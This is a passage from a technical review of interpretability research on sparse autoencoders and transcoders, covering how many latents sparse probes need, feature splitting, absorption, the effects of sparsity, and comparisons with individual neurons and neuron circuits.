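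SAEBench, a public benchmark for sparse autoencoders by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), extends the test to $k$ = 1, 2 and 5. The scores at those values show whether a few latents together do better than one, but not where the curve levels off.

The suite of 113 yes-or-no tasks that Shabalin and Piotrowski ran on newer models comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They asked whether sparse autoencoders help someone who needs a good classifier. In their main experiments, they took Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 activations at the last token of each text and passed them through autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. They ranked the latents by mean difference and trained probes on the top $k$, with $k=16$ and $k=128$. The baselines used the original activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted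 decision trees and a small neural network.

To avoid using the test data to choose a method, they picked the one with the best validation score for each task and reported its test AUC. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the autoencoder probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the autoencoder probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test AUC.

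Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to help more when data were poor. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, but adding autoencoder probes brought no meaningful improvement. When they flipped up to half of the training labels, a 128-latent probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression. On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language, the autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression.

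These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who compared one latent with one coordinate. Kantamneni and colleagues compared up to 128 latents with all the coordinates. A few latents can carry most of a feature's signal, and a probe on them can still be less accurate than a dense probe, because the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect and the sparse probe ignores most of the latents.

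One of their follow-up experiments shows that the extra latents in a probe may not represent the feature. For a probe that detects the phrase "living room" in English sentences, they took the eight latents with the largest mean differences and had a language model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were to the phrase. The top latent responded to mentions of living rooms, and the last to objects and materials in scientific experiments. On sentences in another language, the probe with only the top latent had an AUC 0.024 higher than the probe with all eight. On a logical entailment task, the same pruning raised AUC by 0.052. A gain from $k=1$ to $k=8$ on the original texts can therefore come partly from latents that only happen to correlate with the feature in those texts, which a test on different texts would expose.

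### Feature splitting

When a probe on neurons improves beyond $k=1$, superposition is one possible explanation. When a probe on latents does the same, researchers usually think first of feature splitting, the counterpart of neuron splitting in larger models. A smaller autoencoder might have one latent for mathematics, and a larger one separate latents for algebra and geometry. A probe for mathematics on the larger autoencoder would then need both latents to cover the whole subject.

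Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used this reading to measure splitting. Their task was to identify a token's first letter, for which the labels are indisputable. They used autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they ranked the latents by their weights in a penalised dense probe and trained sparse probes with $k$ from 1 to 15. They counted a split each time adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

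In one autoencoder on the first layer, F1 for the letter L jumped between $k=1$ and $k=2$, because one latent responded to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". The curve for N was nearly flat. Splits like this do little harm to interpretation, since both latents have a clear meaning.

Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.03 after seeing that obvious splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. It misses very uneven splits. If the first latent has perfect precision and recall $r$, its F1 is $2r/(1+r)$, and a second latent that supplies all the missing positives raises F1 by

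$$1-\frac{2r}{1+r} = \frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

This exceeds 0.03 only if $r$ is below about 0.94. If capitals made up 5% of the tokens starting with L, the method would detect no split, even though the two latents divided the letter exactly as before.

### Absorption

A latent can also miss tokens in ways that look arbitrary. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in layer 3 that seemed to represent "starts with S" and detected such tokens with an F1 of 0.81. This latent was inactive on the token "short", although the model can spell that word and a dense probe classified it correctly. A different latent, for variants of the word "short", was active instead.

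The second latent also carried information about the first letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent did on other tokens, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter, but ablation had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from the latent. They call this absorption because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general feature.

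Training favours this because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and "starts with S" is always present when "short" is. Two separate latents need activations of 1 each to rebuild the sum, a total of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the sum perfectly, but the single latent has the lower penalty, so training favours it and the "starts with S" latent stays off.

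Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial activations with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. They then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and feature 1 in 5%. The latent for feature 0 stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present. A probe for feature 0 that used only this latent would have a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, and adding the latent for feature 1 would raise F1 to 1.0. Feature 0 has its own direction and no interference from the other features, so the rise from $k=1$ to $k=2$ would come entirely from how the autoencoder was trained.

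Absorption occurred in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including several they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider autoencoders and in those with fewer active latents per input. Their count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed part or where the main latent is only weakly active.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, repeated the first-letter task on 36 of SAEBench's autoencoders and found that absorption often involves many latents. Most of these latents were for a word or word stem, sometimes together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Each accounted for about 1% of the tokens the main latent missed, and together they accounted for 50% to 71%.

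A sparse-probe curve would barely show gaps of this kind. Suppose the main latent has perfect precision and a recall of 0.70, and each further latent recovers 1% of the missing tokens, or 0.3% of all the positives. F1 then rises from 0.82 at $k=1$ to 0.85 at $k=15$, in steps of about 0.002. These steps are well below the 0.03 threshold for detecting a split, so a reader could mistake the main latent for a dedicated one that makes some random errors, when it actually misses the same words every time.

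Zhang and colleagues also question whether absorption always involves a general feature and a special case of it. In one autoencoder, the latent for S missed 682 tokens that start with S, and 306 of these activated a latent for the fragment "st", which was also active on "estanding". About half of the tokens that activated the absorbing latents did not start with the letter. The latents may simply correspond to different categories from the researchers', closer to "S near the start" than to "starts with S".

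### One concept per latent, several latents per concept

Mueller and colleagues measured both directions of the relation between latents and concepts. Besides the sparse probes, they trained classifiers to predict each concept from all the latents and calculated the share $R_{ij}$ of the prediction of concept $j$ that depended on latent $i$. They then asked how concentrated each concept was:

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{ij}\log_n R_{ij}$$

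With the logarithm to base $n$, where $n$ is the number of latents, this score is 1 if only one latent contributes and 0 if all contribute equally. It falls slowly as more latents contribute, so ten equally important latents out of 10,000 would still give 0.75. A matching score for each latent shows whether that latent matters for only one concept.

The latents scored high on the second measure because most responded to one concept, and relatively low on the first because each concept was spread over many latents. This agrees with the sparse-probe curves for these latents, which generally levelled off at about 10 latents. The curves plot the correlation between the probe's output and the label, so a curve of accuracy or F1 might level off at a different number.

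The ReLU autoencoders were the exception. Their curves were still rising between 10 and 50 latents, probably because so many of their latents were active at once. On Gemma 2 2B, about half of the ReLU autoencoder's latents were active on an average input, compared with less than 1% of the Top-K autoencoder's. Training that allows so many active latents does little to concentrate a concept in a few of them. The same architecture with a stronger sparsity penalty might have given a different curve.

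A latent that responds to one concept doesn't necessarily control only that concept. When Mueller and colleagues increased the activation of the latent most correlated with a concept, the model's final layer usually shifted towards that concept, but often towards or away from unrelated ones too. Their sentences came from a small artificial grammar with only four concepts, so a latent that seemed selective there could respond to other things in ordinary text.

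### How the autoencoder's sparsity changes the answer

The number of active latents per input affects the curve even when the model and the task stay the same. In the one-latent probes of Gao and colleagues, the score rose and then fell as this number grew. It was worse at 512 active latents, where many latents are active on a large share of inputs. Chanin and colleagues found that autoencoders with few active latents had precise letter latents that missed many tokens, while those with many had letter latents that missed fewer tokens but were less precise. F1 was best at 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and at 50 to 100 in the second half. For the larger probes of Kantamneni and colleagues, more active latents were better throughout, perhaps because a probe with many latents can correct the false positives of any one of them.

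Zhang and colleagues studied the effect on fifteen concepts, which were ten classes of photograph and the five star ratings of Yelp reviews. They trained ReLU and Top-K autoencoders on the outputs of an image model and a text-embedding model. They then ranked the latents by their individual F1 scores, without training a probe on them, and counted an input as positive only if all of the top $N$ latents were active, for $N$ up to 20.

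A larger $N$ can lower the score, because each added latent can exclude true positives as well as false ones. With few active latents per input, the curves typically fell from the start, since narrow latents rarely overlap. With a moderate number they rose and then fell, and with a large number they rose slowly. Across concepts, the best $N$ correlated with the number of active latents (rank correlation 0.76 to 0.82). The table gives some of the gains, including three on artificial two-dimensional data.

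| Concept | Autoencoder | F1 with one latent | F1 with several latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial cluster at the edge | ReLU | 0.475 | 0.996 (three) |
| Artificial cluster surrounded by others | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 (seven) |
| Artificial cluster surrounded by others | Top-K | 0.441 | 0.958 (three) |
| Photographs of tench, a fish | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 (five) |
| One-star reviews | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 (three) |

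With ReLU autoencoders, 13 of the 15 concepts had their best score with more than one latent. But when Zhang and colleagues looked for the best score across both ReLU and Top-K autoencoders, 12 of the 15 had it with a single Top-K latent. A researcher studying the same activations might therefore conclude that these concepts are spread over several units if they used only ReLU autoencoders, but that most have a unit of their own if they also tried Top-K.

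Geometry accounts for much of the difference. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can't isolate a cluster that has others all around it. Several together can, by bounding it from different sides. A Top-K latent must also rank among the largest latents on that input, so each competing latent adds another boundary. This makes the Top-K latent more selective, but its activation also depends on many other latents, so a high score from one doesn't mean that the concept is simple or that the latent detects it independently.

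The use of intersections also limits what these counts show about sparse probing. If a concept has split into subtypes that never occur together, no example will activate two of their latents at once, so the best $N$ will be 1. A sparse probe would add the subtypes' latents together and keep improving. The 12 concepts with a single best latent could therefore include some that a probe would detect better with several. Small chance differences in F1 would also raise the ReLU count, because 19 of the 20 possible values of $N$ use more than one latent, but they can't explain gains as large as the one for tench.

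### Neurons against transcoders

Autoencoders and transcoders are worth training only if their latents do better than the neurons they replace. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the neurons of their eight models with transcoders on the 113 tasks. To make the comparison fair, they sparsified the neurons with their own Top-K rule, keeping only the most active on each token. The neurons matched or exceeded the transcoder in all eight comparisons. Transcoders were still better at detecting two-word phrases, although neurons in the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B were far better at this than neurons in dense models.

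The scores may be similar partly because many latents closely match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents whose input and output weights point in nearly the same directions as those of a single neuron. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, such latents made up 5.9% of the dictionary in the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Because they are active much more often than other latents, they accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all latent activations, respectively. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with about 32,000 latents had a close match for 78% of the neurons, and one with 256,000 latents did for 93%.

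A flat curve over latents in a late layer may therefore reflect a feature that a single neuron already detected well. These latents don't match their neurons exactly, since they are active only about a third as often. The lower rate may make them more selective, and it fits the finding that a neuron's strongest activations are more coherent than its weaker ones. Few latents in early layers match a neuron, so a curve over latents there could differ much more from one over neurons.

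The latents that don't resemble a neuron also vary more between training runs. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied the same instability in sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known feature directions. With 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions, the directions a Top-K autoencoder learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones. With 12,288 directions, the similarity fell to 0.18. Nobody knows which case is closer to a real language model. Before treating the number of latents a probe needs as a fact about the model, a researcher should at least check that it stays the same when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start.

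### Sparse circuits in neurons

Work that uses no probes also provides evidence that neurons can be good units. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, meaning sets of units that together produce some behaviour of the model. The behaviour they studied was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "the parents". They scored each neuron by how much its activation changed when the subject switched between singular and plural, multiplied by how strongly the model's preference for the right verb depended on that activation. They kept the highest-scoring neurons.

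Arora and colleagues evaluated each set in two ways. First they fixed everything outside the set at its average activation and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb form remained. Then they fixed the set and left the rest alone. With about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons, nearly all of the preference remained in the first test and almost none in the second. Earlier work had found that circuits of autoencoder latents were much smaller than circuits of neurons, but the difference disappeared when they read the neurons inside the MLP instead of its output and used a more accurate scoring method.

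This is stronger evidence that the model uses these neurons than a probe's score is, but it doesn't show that any of them is dedicated to one feature. The ablations used only short sentences built from four templates, so the same neurons could have unrelated roles in other text. The figure of 200 also isn't comparable with a probe's $k$, because it counts a neuron twice if it matters at two token positions, and it covers every step from detecting that the subject is plural to raising the score of "are". Any of those steps could depend on a single neuron or on dozens.
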